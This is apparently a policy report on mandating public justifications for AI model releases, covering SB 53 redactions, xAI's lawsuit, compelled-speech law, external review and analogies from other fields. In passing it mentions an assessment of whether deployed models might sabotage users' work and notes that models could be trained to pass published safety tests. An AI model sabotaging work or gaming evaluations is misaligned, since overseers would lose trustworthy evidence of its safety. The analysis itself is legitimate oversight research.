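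That benefit may depend more on appearances than on reasons. If customers are equally impressed by a 200-page system card that never explains why the company released the model, the developer can gain the reputation without giving rivals anything useful. A finding that a model is dangerous worries regulators but may persuade investors that the model is powerful, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. A developer may therefore be willing to publish frightening test results but much less willing to say why it accepted the risk.

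Proprietary costs tend to fall over time, as Verrecchia notes, and in AI they may fall quickly. A rival would be far more interested in the filter on Brockway's current model than in one from two models ago. A rule could therefore let developers publish the sensitive parts of their reasons six or twelve months after a release. Customers would get those parts too late to use them when choosing a product, but Brockway's executives would know when they made the decision that their full reasons would eventually become public.

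## How trade-secret protection limits explanation duties

Trade-secret law protects a developer's methods much better than its reasons. A company can plausibly claim that the design of a safety filter is a trade secret, but it can seldom claim this for its judgement that the filter is good enough. A weak claim may succeed anyway, because California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their published documents and doesn't assign anyone to check what they remove. Free-speech law, by contrast, gives more protection to the reasons. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let California demand certain facts from companies but not predictions and value judgements, which largely make up a release justification. No court is known to have ruled on a duty to explain an AI release, so applying existing rulings to such a duty is an inference.

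### What counts as a trade secret

To be a trade secret, information must be commercially valuable because competitors don't have it, and the company must actually keep it secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality agreements (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*).

Almost anything can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh's examples from AI include training data, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could count.

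Brockway's filter design easily qualifies as a trade secret. The discovery that another type of filter failed might also qualify, since it would save a rival from trying it. The figure of three successful attacks in 200 is a harder case, because it could put off a customer but wouldn't help a rival build anything. Brockway's opinion that three is tolerable is even harder to present as a secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for specific details than for general or abstract information, which gives less away.

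### SB 53's redaction clause

When a developer publishes a document to comply with SB 53, it may redact what is necessary to protect

- its trade secrets,
- its cybersecurity,
- public safety, or
- the national security of the United States.

It may also redact whatever it must in order to comply with another federal or state law.

The published version must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the developer can without revealing what it is protecting. Brockway might write, "We removed two paragraphs on the architecture of our filter because competitors could copy it." A reader would then know roughly what was removed. But the act sets no standard for a sufficient justification, so "commercially sensitive information removed" might also be enough.

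California's enacted law requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. It doesn't require them to send the full text to anyone, and it has no procedure for officials to request it. When Hattingh compared four state bills in September 2025, California's was the only one that didn't let the state's attorney general request the unredacted version.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for up to $1 million per violation. An unjustified redaction could make a document non-compliant, and the attorney general could presumably obtain the full text during a lawsuit. But the office would first need a reason to suspect a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the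 attorney general's own suspicions.

Whistleblowers are probably the best of these sources. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. These employees are the most likely to know whether a redaction hides a filter's design or a failed test. But they would still have to conclude that the redaction was illegal, rather than just broader than necessary, and then report their own employer over a few missing paragraphs.

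The clause covers only published documents. As the legal commentator Andrea Martinez points out, developers presumably can't redact the risk summaries they send to California's Office of Emergency Services, even if those summaries contain a supplier's or outside tester's information. Developers may break a confidentiality agreement by redacting too little, or SB 53 by redacting too much. Martinez recommends rewriting such agreements to permit the disclosures the act requires. This would also stop developers from using contracts they drafted themselves as an excuse for withholding information.

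No known study has counted developers' redactions under SB 53, and a count would miss anything they left out of their summaries. The redaction clause matters more for frameworks, which developers must publish in full.

Hattingh proposes that laws of this kind bar developers from invoking trade secrecy for information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers would also send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the substance. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge trade-secret claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

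The second change would deal with false claims of secrecy. Hattingh considers the first more important, because it would also show developers early how the government will treat their secrets. The first change would also cover genuine trade secrets that are essential to safety. Suppose Brockway invented an unusually efficient test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole test, and nobody outside the company could judge whether passing it meant anything.

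### Commercial secrets and dangerous details

SB 53 puts commercial and security grounds for withholding information in the same clause, but they call for different treatment. Hiding the architecture of its filter from rivals protects Brockway's revenue. The public is safer if Brockway withholds the exact wording that got testers past the filter, because a reader could use that wording to get help with a pathogen.

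The public's interest in disclosure can outweigh a company's revenue. Hattingh's proposed exception would apply only to trade secrets, so a developer could still redact on security grounds. A rule that opened redacted passages after a year would suit trade secrets, because rivals lose interest in an old filter within a few model generations. But instructions for producing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, so the same rule would be reckless for security redactions.

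Trade-secret and security grounds for withholding a passage also need different reviewers. A lawyer who knows the industry can judge whether rivals would gain from the passage. The state needs a specialist, possibly one with a security clearance, to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

A paragraph may contain both trade secrets and security-sensitive information, so a company can cite security, the more respectable reason, for redacting it. Few officials will want to insist on publishing something that a developer describes as a danger to public safety. The company may also describe a security redaction more vaguely, because SB 53 requires a description only as far as the underlying concern permits. The act requires a justification but does not expressly require developers to label each redaction as commercial or security-related. One remedy would be to require those labels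 and have the developer give the reviewer the two groups separately.

Security grounds rarely justify withholding the reasons altogether. Brockway can remove the successful prompts and still explain that each attack took a trained biologist about a day and produced nothing that isn't in textbooks. The exception is a reason that points attackers to a weakness, such as the filter working poorly in one language. Brockway could tell a regulator this and publish only that it had found a gap and was restricting access until it had a fix.

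### xAI's objection that disclosure takes its property

California's AB 2013 is the first major American test of compelled disclosure by AI developers. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022 and, unlike SB 53, makes no exception for trade secrets.

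Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals don't use, and that the summaries would give those rivals a "roadmap". It also argued that consumers care how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about datasets.

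xAI's property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property in this sense. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides while the government was promising confidentiality. A later law allowed the agency to publish such data. The Court held that the government could not simply go back on its promise for the data Monsanto had already submitted. For data that the company submitted after the new law, when no promise applied, the same disclosure rule was not a taking.

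The outcome therefore depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it invested in the information or handed it over. Lower courts have sometimes interpreted this standard in companies' favor. Hattingh describes a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. No one had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that the company could expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

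xAI made two versions of the argument. One was that AB 2013 takes its secrets outright, as if the state had seized a piece of land. Hattingh knew of no case in which anyone had won such a claim over trade secrets. The other was that the law restricts the secrets so severely that it amounts to a taking. For that claim courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the rule and the company's reasonable expectations.

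Hattingh sets out several replies California could make. A summary can disclose that a company filters its data without disclosing how. The state may attach conditions to doing business in its market, and it already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. xAI could hardly rely on a long tradition of keeping training data secret, because AI is a new industry. The information is also useful to the public. For example, researchers can check whether a model saw the test questions during training, which would make its test results less reliable. The argument about conditions is weaker for older models, because a company that released one in 2022 can't now decide to stay out of the market. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the same purposes.

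On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its data-cleaning methods distinctive, and it acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. He also found it too early to decide whether the law was unconstitutionally vague. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

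In court, xAI had to identify its trade secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general industry knowledge, and it could not. SB 53's redaction clause seems generous by comparison, because a developer can redact a passage on an equally vague theory and the redaction stands unless someone sues.

The exemption makes SB 53 easier to defend as constitutional, since a law that lets companies keep their trade secrets is hard to challenge as a taking. But Hattingh warns that if the law protects every trade secret in safety documents for years, developers may come to reasonably expect that protection. A future legislature that wanted the information could then face the same argument that Philip Morris won with. Under *Monsanto*, a state that may want more disclosure later is better off reserving the right to require it from the start.

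A duty to state reasons would probably survive this trade-secret objection more easily than AB 2013 would. A statement that Brockway accepts three successful attacks in 200 is general, reveals no technique and concerns a risk of mass death. Developers could confidentially give a regulator any details that reveal a technique or launch date.

### Compelled speech, facts and reasons

The free-speech objection is a greater threat to a duty to explain. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel people and companies to speak, and the outcome usually depends on which test a court applies. If a law regulates commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict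 scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and states often lose.

Judge Bernal applied the intermediate test to AB 2013 because the summaries help customers compare AI products. xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility" of winning, according to the passage quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but that was not enough to suspend the law. PPC Land reports that the judge considered the evidence too limited to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed.

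xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

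Even a clear win for California would settle little about whether a state can require developers to give reasons, because AB 2013 requires them to disclose facts. Two other Ninth Circuit cases are more relevant to that question.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which xAI cites in its motion, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the state was demanding the companies' views on contested subjects rather than commercial information, and that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment.

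The newer case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, concerned two Californian laws on climate disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court divided them on 9 November:

| What companies had to disclose | Test | Result at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Duty stands |
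| Emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Duty probably unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change, and measures to address them | Strict scrutiny | Duty probably unconstitutional |

The last row is the most relevant to AI releases. The court distinguished reports of past emissions from assessments of climate risk, which require a company to predict uncertain events and to judge how climate change should affect its business. It considered such judgements subjective, value-laden and politically contested.

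For Brockway, the number of successful attacks is a fact about the past. "We don't expect anyone to find a faster attack within six months" is a prediction, and "three in 200 is tolerable" is a value judgement. The reasoning clause that California dropped in September 2025 would have required both predictions and value judgements. SB 53 isn't entirely safe either, because a summary of a catastrophic risk assessment necessarily includes predictions.

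California would have good arguments for treating a release justification differently. The justification concerns a product the company is about to sell, and customers could use it to choose between models. Judge Bernal classified AB 2013 as a rule about commercial speech for the same reason. The court in *Sanchez* considered some of the climate information too remote from what investors needed, but a hospital deciding whether to buy Brockway's model has an obvious interest in why the company thinks it is safe. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also hard to dismiss. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports free speech, filed a brief on California's side in the xAI case. According to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argued that governments should have considerable leeway to require companies to disclose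 accurate and useful information about commercial products. This argument, too, is easier to make for disclosing facts than for disclosing opinions.

If a court nevertheless applied strict scrutiny, California might lose. The *Sanchez* judges suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. A judge could similarly point out that some AI developers already promise to publish their reasons, or that California could set safety standards for releases, although Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have set some.

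None of this is final. *Sanchez* was a 2–1 decision on whether to suspend the laws before trial. The dissenting judge would have blocked even the reports of companies' own emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes review by a larger panel or the Supreme Court as possible. Separately, the pharmaceutical industry association PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that treated drug-price disclosures as commercial speech, as its *Petition Appendix* (2026) shows.

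A legislature could reduce the risk by asking for reasons as historical facts. The law could require Brockway to publish the reasons it recorded when it approved the release, the options it rejected and the objections it received, rather than to explain why its model is acceptably safe. It is a matter of fact whether the chief executive wrote on 5 March that three successful attacks were tolerable. This version would also fit the psychology better, because a company that had to publish its pre-launch record would find it harder to invent reasons afterwards. Companies could respond by recording as little as possible, so the law would also have to require them to keep a record, which might revive the constitutional objection.

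### Letting a regulator read everything

A reviewer who reads the full justification in confidence can test it without publishing its secrets. Under Measure 7.7 of the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office their unredacted Model Reports, so officials see both the reasons that Measure 7.2 requires and the evidence behind them. A developer could tell the officials that a better filter was two months away, and they could ask why it had not delayed the release, without any competitor learning the timetable.

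An American version might also be safer in court. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal distinguished rules that make a company address the public directly from rules that make it report to the government. It also reports that Ninth Circuit precedent generally applies strict scrutiny to the first kind unless the speech is commercial. A confidential filing is a report to the government, but *X Corp.* also involved reports to a public official, so a filing requirement might still fail in court.

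A confidential justification has a narrower audience than a published one, which could be read by a specialist whom nobody at Brockway had thought of. The company also gradually learns the preferences of the officials who review its confidential arguments, which weakens its incentive to criticise its own reasoning. The public has to trust that these officials are competent and asked the difficult questions. Publishing the questions, with the company's secrets removed, would let the public check some of this.

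### Outside reviewers who publish a verdict

An outside reviewer can read the full report and publish an opinion on it. Anthropic tried this before any law required it. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on whether its deployed models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the report with access to evidence that was not in the public version. Both agreed with the overall risk assessment but published doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

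Readers learned from the outside review that an organisation with better access than theirs had looked for weaknesses, found some, and still accepted the conclusion. Anthropic could not credibly provide that assurance itself. The reviewer's published doubts make its agreement more convincing, because a reviewer who wanted only to please the company could have left them out.

METR's review could not affect the original launches, because customers were already using the models. Readers also can't tell how much of METR's agreement depended on evidence they haven't seen. Anthropic commissioned the review voluntarily and could have chosen another reviewer or none. A reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill for future access has a reason to be gentle, although there is no sign that METR was.

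A reviewer's verdict has to be specific to be useful. Brockway's customers would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the report and found it reasonable." The reviewer could instead write, "We read the redacted paragraphs. They describe the filter's design and do not weaken the claim that each attack took a day. We disagree that this makes the remaining risk tolerable, because the testers had no help from a second AI model." This verdict reveals no secrets, and an outside biologist could dispute it.

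The drawback is again that developers can predict what their audience wants, perhaps more easily than with a regulator. Few organisations have the skill to review such reports, and developers soon learn what each one looks for. A public body could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewer after the developer has submitted its report.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. Unlike a reviewer such as METR, an auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own rules. If Brockway's framework requires three weeks of testing, an auditor can check internal records to see whether the tests took place. Judging whether three successful attacks are tolerable is a different task, so a company can pass an audit with a poor argument for release.

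Earlier Illinois and Michigan bills would have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year, whose duties would have included checking compliance with the redaction rules. Hattingh expected these checks to deter blatant abuse, but doubted that auditors chosen by the developers, with many other things to check, would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim of secrecy. If the audits under SB 315 work similarly, they will provide better evidence about developers' procedures than about their reasons. A yearly audit may also come months after the release it examines.

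Evaluators who work inside the company could see a decision before it is final. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator at Brockway could read the tester's ten-page memo about the attacks and notice if the chief executive received only a green box in its place. No other arrangement described here gives a comparable chance to see whether the reasons came before the decision.

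Closeness is also the main disadvantage. Evaluators who share an office with the developers for months may come to share their assumptions, and staff will learn which objections the evaluators tend to raise. The company controls access to the building and the computer accounts, and because both promises are voluntary, it could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. How much the public learns will depend on the contract. If the evaluators may publish their conclusions without the company's approval, subject only to a check for secrets and dangerous details, executives have to expect outside scrutiny they can't fully control. A company veto over publication would make the evaluators more like confidential consultants.

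## What happened in other fields that had to publish reasons or results

In other fields, requirements to give reasons have sometimes changed how people make decisions and sometimes only produced paperwork. Members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee seem to have prepared more thoroughly once they knew their debates would become public, but they also argued less freely. Chinese judges who wrote down their reasons before deciding paid less attention to an irrelevant fact about the defendant. British companies that must explain why they depart from a governance code have often given empty explanations, and the safety case for a British military aircraft missed the risk of the fire that later killed its crew. Los Angeles restaurants had to display an inspection grade but did not have to give reasons. Their inspection scores rose, but researchers dispute whether fewer people fell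 ill. None of these cases involves AI, so the evidence is indirect.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that nearly verbatim transcripts had survived in an archive (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members expected it to do the same with new ones, and it formally decided to do so in February 1995.

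The rule change gave researchers a natural experiment because it was sudden and happened for reasons unrelated to how well the committee debated. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had told Congress that members could not think aloud if their half-formed ideas might soon become public. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested part of that fear. Because the committee's votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it, the two researchers looked at disagreement voiced in the discussion. Their 2004 working paper reports that publication made members less inclined to disagree with the chairman, both on the interest rate and on the committee's stated leaning about future policy.

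Hansen and his co-authors point out a weakness in comparing the years before and after 1993: the economy changed too, and members may argue less when there is less to disagree about. They therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Outsiders already have a settled opinion of long-serving members, so one more transcript will hardly change it. Newcomers have more reputation to win or lose, so they should change their behavior more if publication affects members through their careers.

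The data came from 149 meetings under Greenspan between 1987 and 2006. A computer model sorted the words into topics, treating each statement as a mixture of topics and each topic as a weighted list of words. This let the researchers measure how many topics a member covered. They also used simpler measures, such as how often the member spoke and used numbers.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the economy after weeks of preparation, and the chairman said little. After 1993, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in this part than experienced members did. In the second part, the chairman opened by saying what he thought the committee should do, and the others responded. Here the newer members spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used fewer words expressing disagreement.

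The same people therefore seem to have prepared better and conformed more. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, which suggests they were bringing more useful information. The researchers conclude that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of open disagreement.

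This careful study measures what members said in meetings. It doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates, since a member can influence which topics the chairman discusses without improving his judgement. Some of the debate may also have moved to private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Such conversations were harder to arrange with the presidents of the regional banks, who work in other cities. The results were stronger for those presidents alone, so private meetings are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

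At Brockway, the safety team's test report resembles the first part of a Fed meeting, and the launch discussion resembles the second. If the result carries over, a duty to publish would improve the report but make junior staff less willing to contradict the chief executive in the discussion. The company could reduce this reluctance by having the chief executive speak last.

### Judges who write their reasons first

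The Fed study can't separate the effect of working out one's reasons from the effect of being watched. Experiments with Chinese judges come closer to separating the two. For *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) gave invented cases to judges attending training courses in Zhejiang province.

In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law called for full compensation, but a judge might award less out of sympathy for the man. All 81 judges had to decide the case and give written reasons, and only the order differed. Full compensation was ordered by 32% of those who decided first and 65% of those who wrote their reasons first.

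The judges who decided first were also more confident, averaging 69% compared with 56%. Liu suspects that they had convinced themselves of their own verdicts. This fits the laboratory experiments on defensive bolstering, but these participants were professionals doing a task close to their daily work.

A second set of experiments, with 145 judges, tested whether writing reasons keeps judges from being influenced by an irrelevant fact. Three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence and, if so, sentence her. Half of them also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. The table gives the average sentence in years.

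| Procedure | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The bribe added well over a year to the sentence when judges decided straight away, and about four months when they wrote first. A compulsory one-minute wait reduced the effect about as much as writing did, so much of the benefit may come from slowing down. Another case included a relevant fact, a thief's earlier conviction, instead of an irrelevant one. Judges added roughly a year for it whether or not they wrote first, which suggests that writing didn't make them ignore facts that should count.

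These groups were small. The reduction from 1.30 to 0.34 years was only marginally statistically significant, and the result for the one-minute wait fell just short of marginal significance. The judges also decided imaginary cases in a few minutes each, on laptops and phones during a class.

Liu tested publicity separately, and the result is less encouraging for a duty to publish. He told some judges that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their decisions with the judges' names removed. This made no visible difference, as 64% of these judges ordered an insurance company to pay in full, compared with 62% of the others. Liu admits that anonymous discussion by students is a very mild form of exposure, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from stronger publicity. But it doesn't support the idea that having an audience adds to the effect of writing reasons.

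In the published version of the research, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, Liu (2018) also found that delegating the writing to someone else, as many judges do with their clerks, reinforced the bias. This finding matters more for companies, because an AI developer's chief executive who decides on a launch and has a team write up the reasons is in much the same position.

Written reasons can also hide what influenced a decision. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but wrote only about precedent and policy, not the defendant's character. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify a biased decision. A reader of Brockway's justification would have the same difficulty identifying what influenced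 the launch date, because the biology in the document could be correct even if the real reason for the date was a rival's announcement.

### Comply or explain

For decades, the UK's corporate governance code has let a listed company either follow each provision, such as having a committee of independent directors decide executives' pay, or say in its annual report why it doesn't. No regulator has to approve the explanation. Shareholders are supposed to read it and object if it is poor.

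*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It found that compliance with the UK's corporate governance code rose, and that companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations. An earlier version (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), which covers eight provisions, reports that average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91%. In 17% of departures, the company gave no explanation, although the code required one.

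Most of the other explanations were too general to be useful. The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it cited circumstances of the company that a reader could verify. GlaxoSmithKline met this standard in 2002 when it defended long notice periods for its directors as a way to protect its intellectual property. Reuters failed to meet it in 1999 when it wrote that it had not named a senior independent director because it "considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". Roughly two in ten departures came with no explanation, six with an unconvincing one and two with a real one.

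Companies also rarely improved their explanations, and tended to repeat the same text every year until they complied. The researchers blame shareholders, who pressed for compliance and paid little attention to the reasons companies gave. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no outside directors on its board. Shareholders seem not to have minded until a run of profit warnings began in July 2004, and the first outside director joined in March 2005.

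Some evidence suggests that the explanations contained useful information. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave general explanations or none. Adjusting for company size and valuation raised the difference to more than 12%. The researchers conclude that investors were overlooking a sign of bad management. But a gap that large is somewhat suspect, and they did not adjust for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

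The study's main weakness is that every company in it was subject to the code, so it shows how companies explained themselves but not how they would have run their boards without the duty. Sorting the explanations also involved judgement, and the sorting was generous, because a specific explanation counted as good even if it made little business sense.

Later reviews describe slow and uneven progress. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) reports that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the code, informally reviewed about 60 annual reports and found a minority of explanations "rather perfunctory". The document also cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton in which two-thirds of the large companies that departed from the code explained why in meaningful detail. That is much better than the result for 1998 to 2004, but the two studies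 may have used different standards for a good explanation.

In 2021 the regulator still complained that too many companies in a random sample of 100 were striving to declare strict compliance, which led to boilerplate (FRC, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*, 2021). A later annual review again found unexplained departures, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. By November 2025 the FRC (2025) found that companies were giving clearer and more specific explanations. Of the 100 companies in that review, 25 had departed from a provision, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting* (2025).

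Four months later, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) was more critical. It says the regulator's reviews had found several companies that claimed full compliance while clearly departing from the code. It also quotes a company whose whole explanation for its chair's lack of independence was that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when it appointed the chair. The FRC asks companies to give the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and any safeguards, and to say when they expect to comply. Brockway could use the same list for a release.

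California's SB 53 has a similar rule, which lets a developer change the commitments in its framework if it publishes a justification. The British experience suggests that developers may write one safe sentence and reuse it. They may also avoid the duty by making their frameworks so vague that hardly anything they do counts as a change. This is easier for them than for British companies, which don't write the code they report against.

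### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

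The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In Haddon-Cave's view, the people preparing it had no real doubt about the answer. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and those involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as a documentary exercise instead of an analytical one. The people preparing it collected evidence for a conclusion they already held, and they missed the danger of a catastrophic fire.

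In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that the military's system had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He complained that safety cases were very long, obscurely worded and routinely outsourced, that the people who operated the aircraft were too little involved, and that audits checked only the process. His inquiry had recommended calling the documents "risk cases" instead, a name that doesn't presume safety.

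The evidence here comes from comparing the safety case with what investigators found after the crash. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, but this is an expert's judgement made with hindsight. People studied this document closely because the aircraft crashed, and nobody knows how many equally careless safety cases covered aircraft that never did, or how many good ones prevented an accident. The Independent reported that the inquiry also blamed the ministry for sacrificing safety to save money.

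The Nimrod safety case shows that having an independent adviser doesn't guarantee a reliable review. It wasn't written for the public, so we can't tell whether publication would have helped. An outside engineer might have spotted the fire risk, or might have assumed, like everyone else, that an aircraft with such a record was sound. An AI developer could make the same assumption each time it releases a slightly better model. If Brockway has sold four earlier models without a disaster, the people writing about the fifth may start from the belief that it is safe, even though the old record doesn't show that its new abilities are.

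### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. An inspector scores the kitchen out of 100, and a restaurant with at least 90 points gets an A. Unlike mandatory public justification, this system discloses a result without requiring the owner to explain anything.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie evaluated Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so the economists could compare restaurants under different rules as well as before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue came to depend more on hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. For years the cards were a favourite example of how simple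 disclosure can prevent harm.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader dispute the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had raised hospital admissions in southern California before the cards arrived, and admissions would have fallen even without them as the outbreak subsided. The rest of the state was therefore a poor comparison. After accounting for the outbreak, they found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

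Their reanalysis does not overturn the rise in inspection scores, but higher scores may not mean fewer infections. Kitchens may have become cleaner in ways that raise scores but do little to prevent infection. Inspectors may also have become reluctant to give an 89 when one more point would earn an A. Similarly, AI developers could train models to do well on published safety tests, so rising test results would not by themselves show that releases had become safer.

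### How close these cases come to an AI release

The table compares the cases with a rule that would make developers publish their reasons by launch day. The last row is an inference, since no such rule is in force.

| Case | Audience | Timing | Ease of checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Economists, politicians, financial markets | Members know before they speak, and the public reads it five years later | Every word is on record, but experts disagree about the right interest rate | Reputation and career |
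| Chinese judges | The researcher, and students in one experiment | Before or after the decision, depending on the group | Easy, because the researcher planted the irrelevant fact | None |
| Comply or explain | Shareholders | Once a year, often after the board has settled the matter | Departures are fairly easy to see, the merits of the reasons are not | Little, until the company does badly |
| Nimrod | The ministry and its contractors | After 30 years of flying | Hard, and only for engineers with access | None until the crash, then an inquiry that named ten people |
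| Restaurant grades | Customers at the door | After each inspection | Easy, because an inspector has already checked | Customers go elsewhere |
| AI release reasons | Customers, rivals, critics, officials | By launch, perhaps after the real decision | Hard without access to the model and the test records | Uncertain |

Comply or explain is the closest match in form. A company writes a public text about its own conduct, with lawyers' help, for readers who mostly care about something else. AI is the harder case for two reasons. First, anyone can count the independent directors on a board, so the FRC could catch companies making false claims, but an outsider can't check Brockway's count of 200 attacks on the filter. Second, shareholders who ignore a poor explanation risk their own money, while the people harmed by a dangerous model may never have heard of the company.

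The Nimrod safety case is closer in substance, because it also had to show that a complicated machine would not kill people. Unlike an AI model, the aircraft had a long record of use and parts that engineers could take out and inspect. The ministry was both the customer and a co-author of the safety case, and no rival was about to launch a competing aircraft. Other things being equal, commercial pressure would probably make an AI developer's document worse than the Nimrod's, although more people would read it if it were published.

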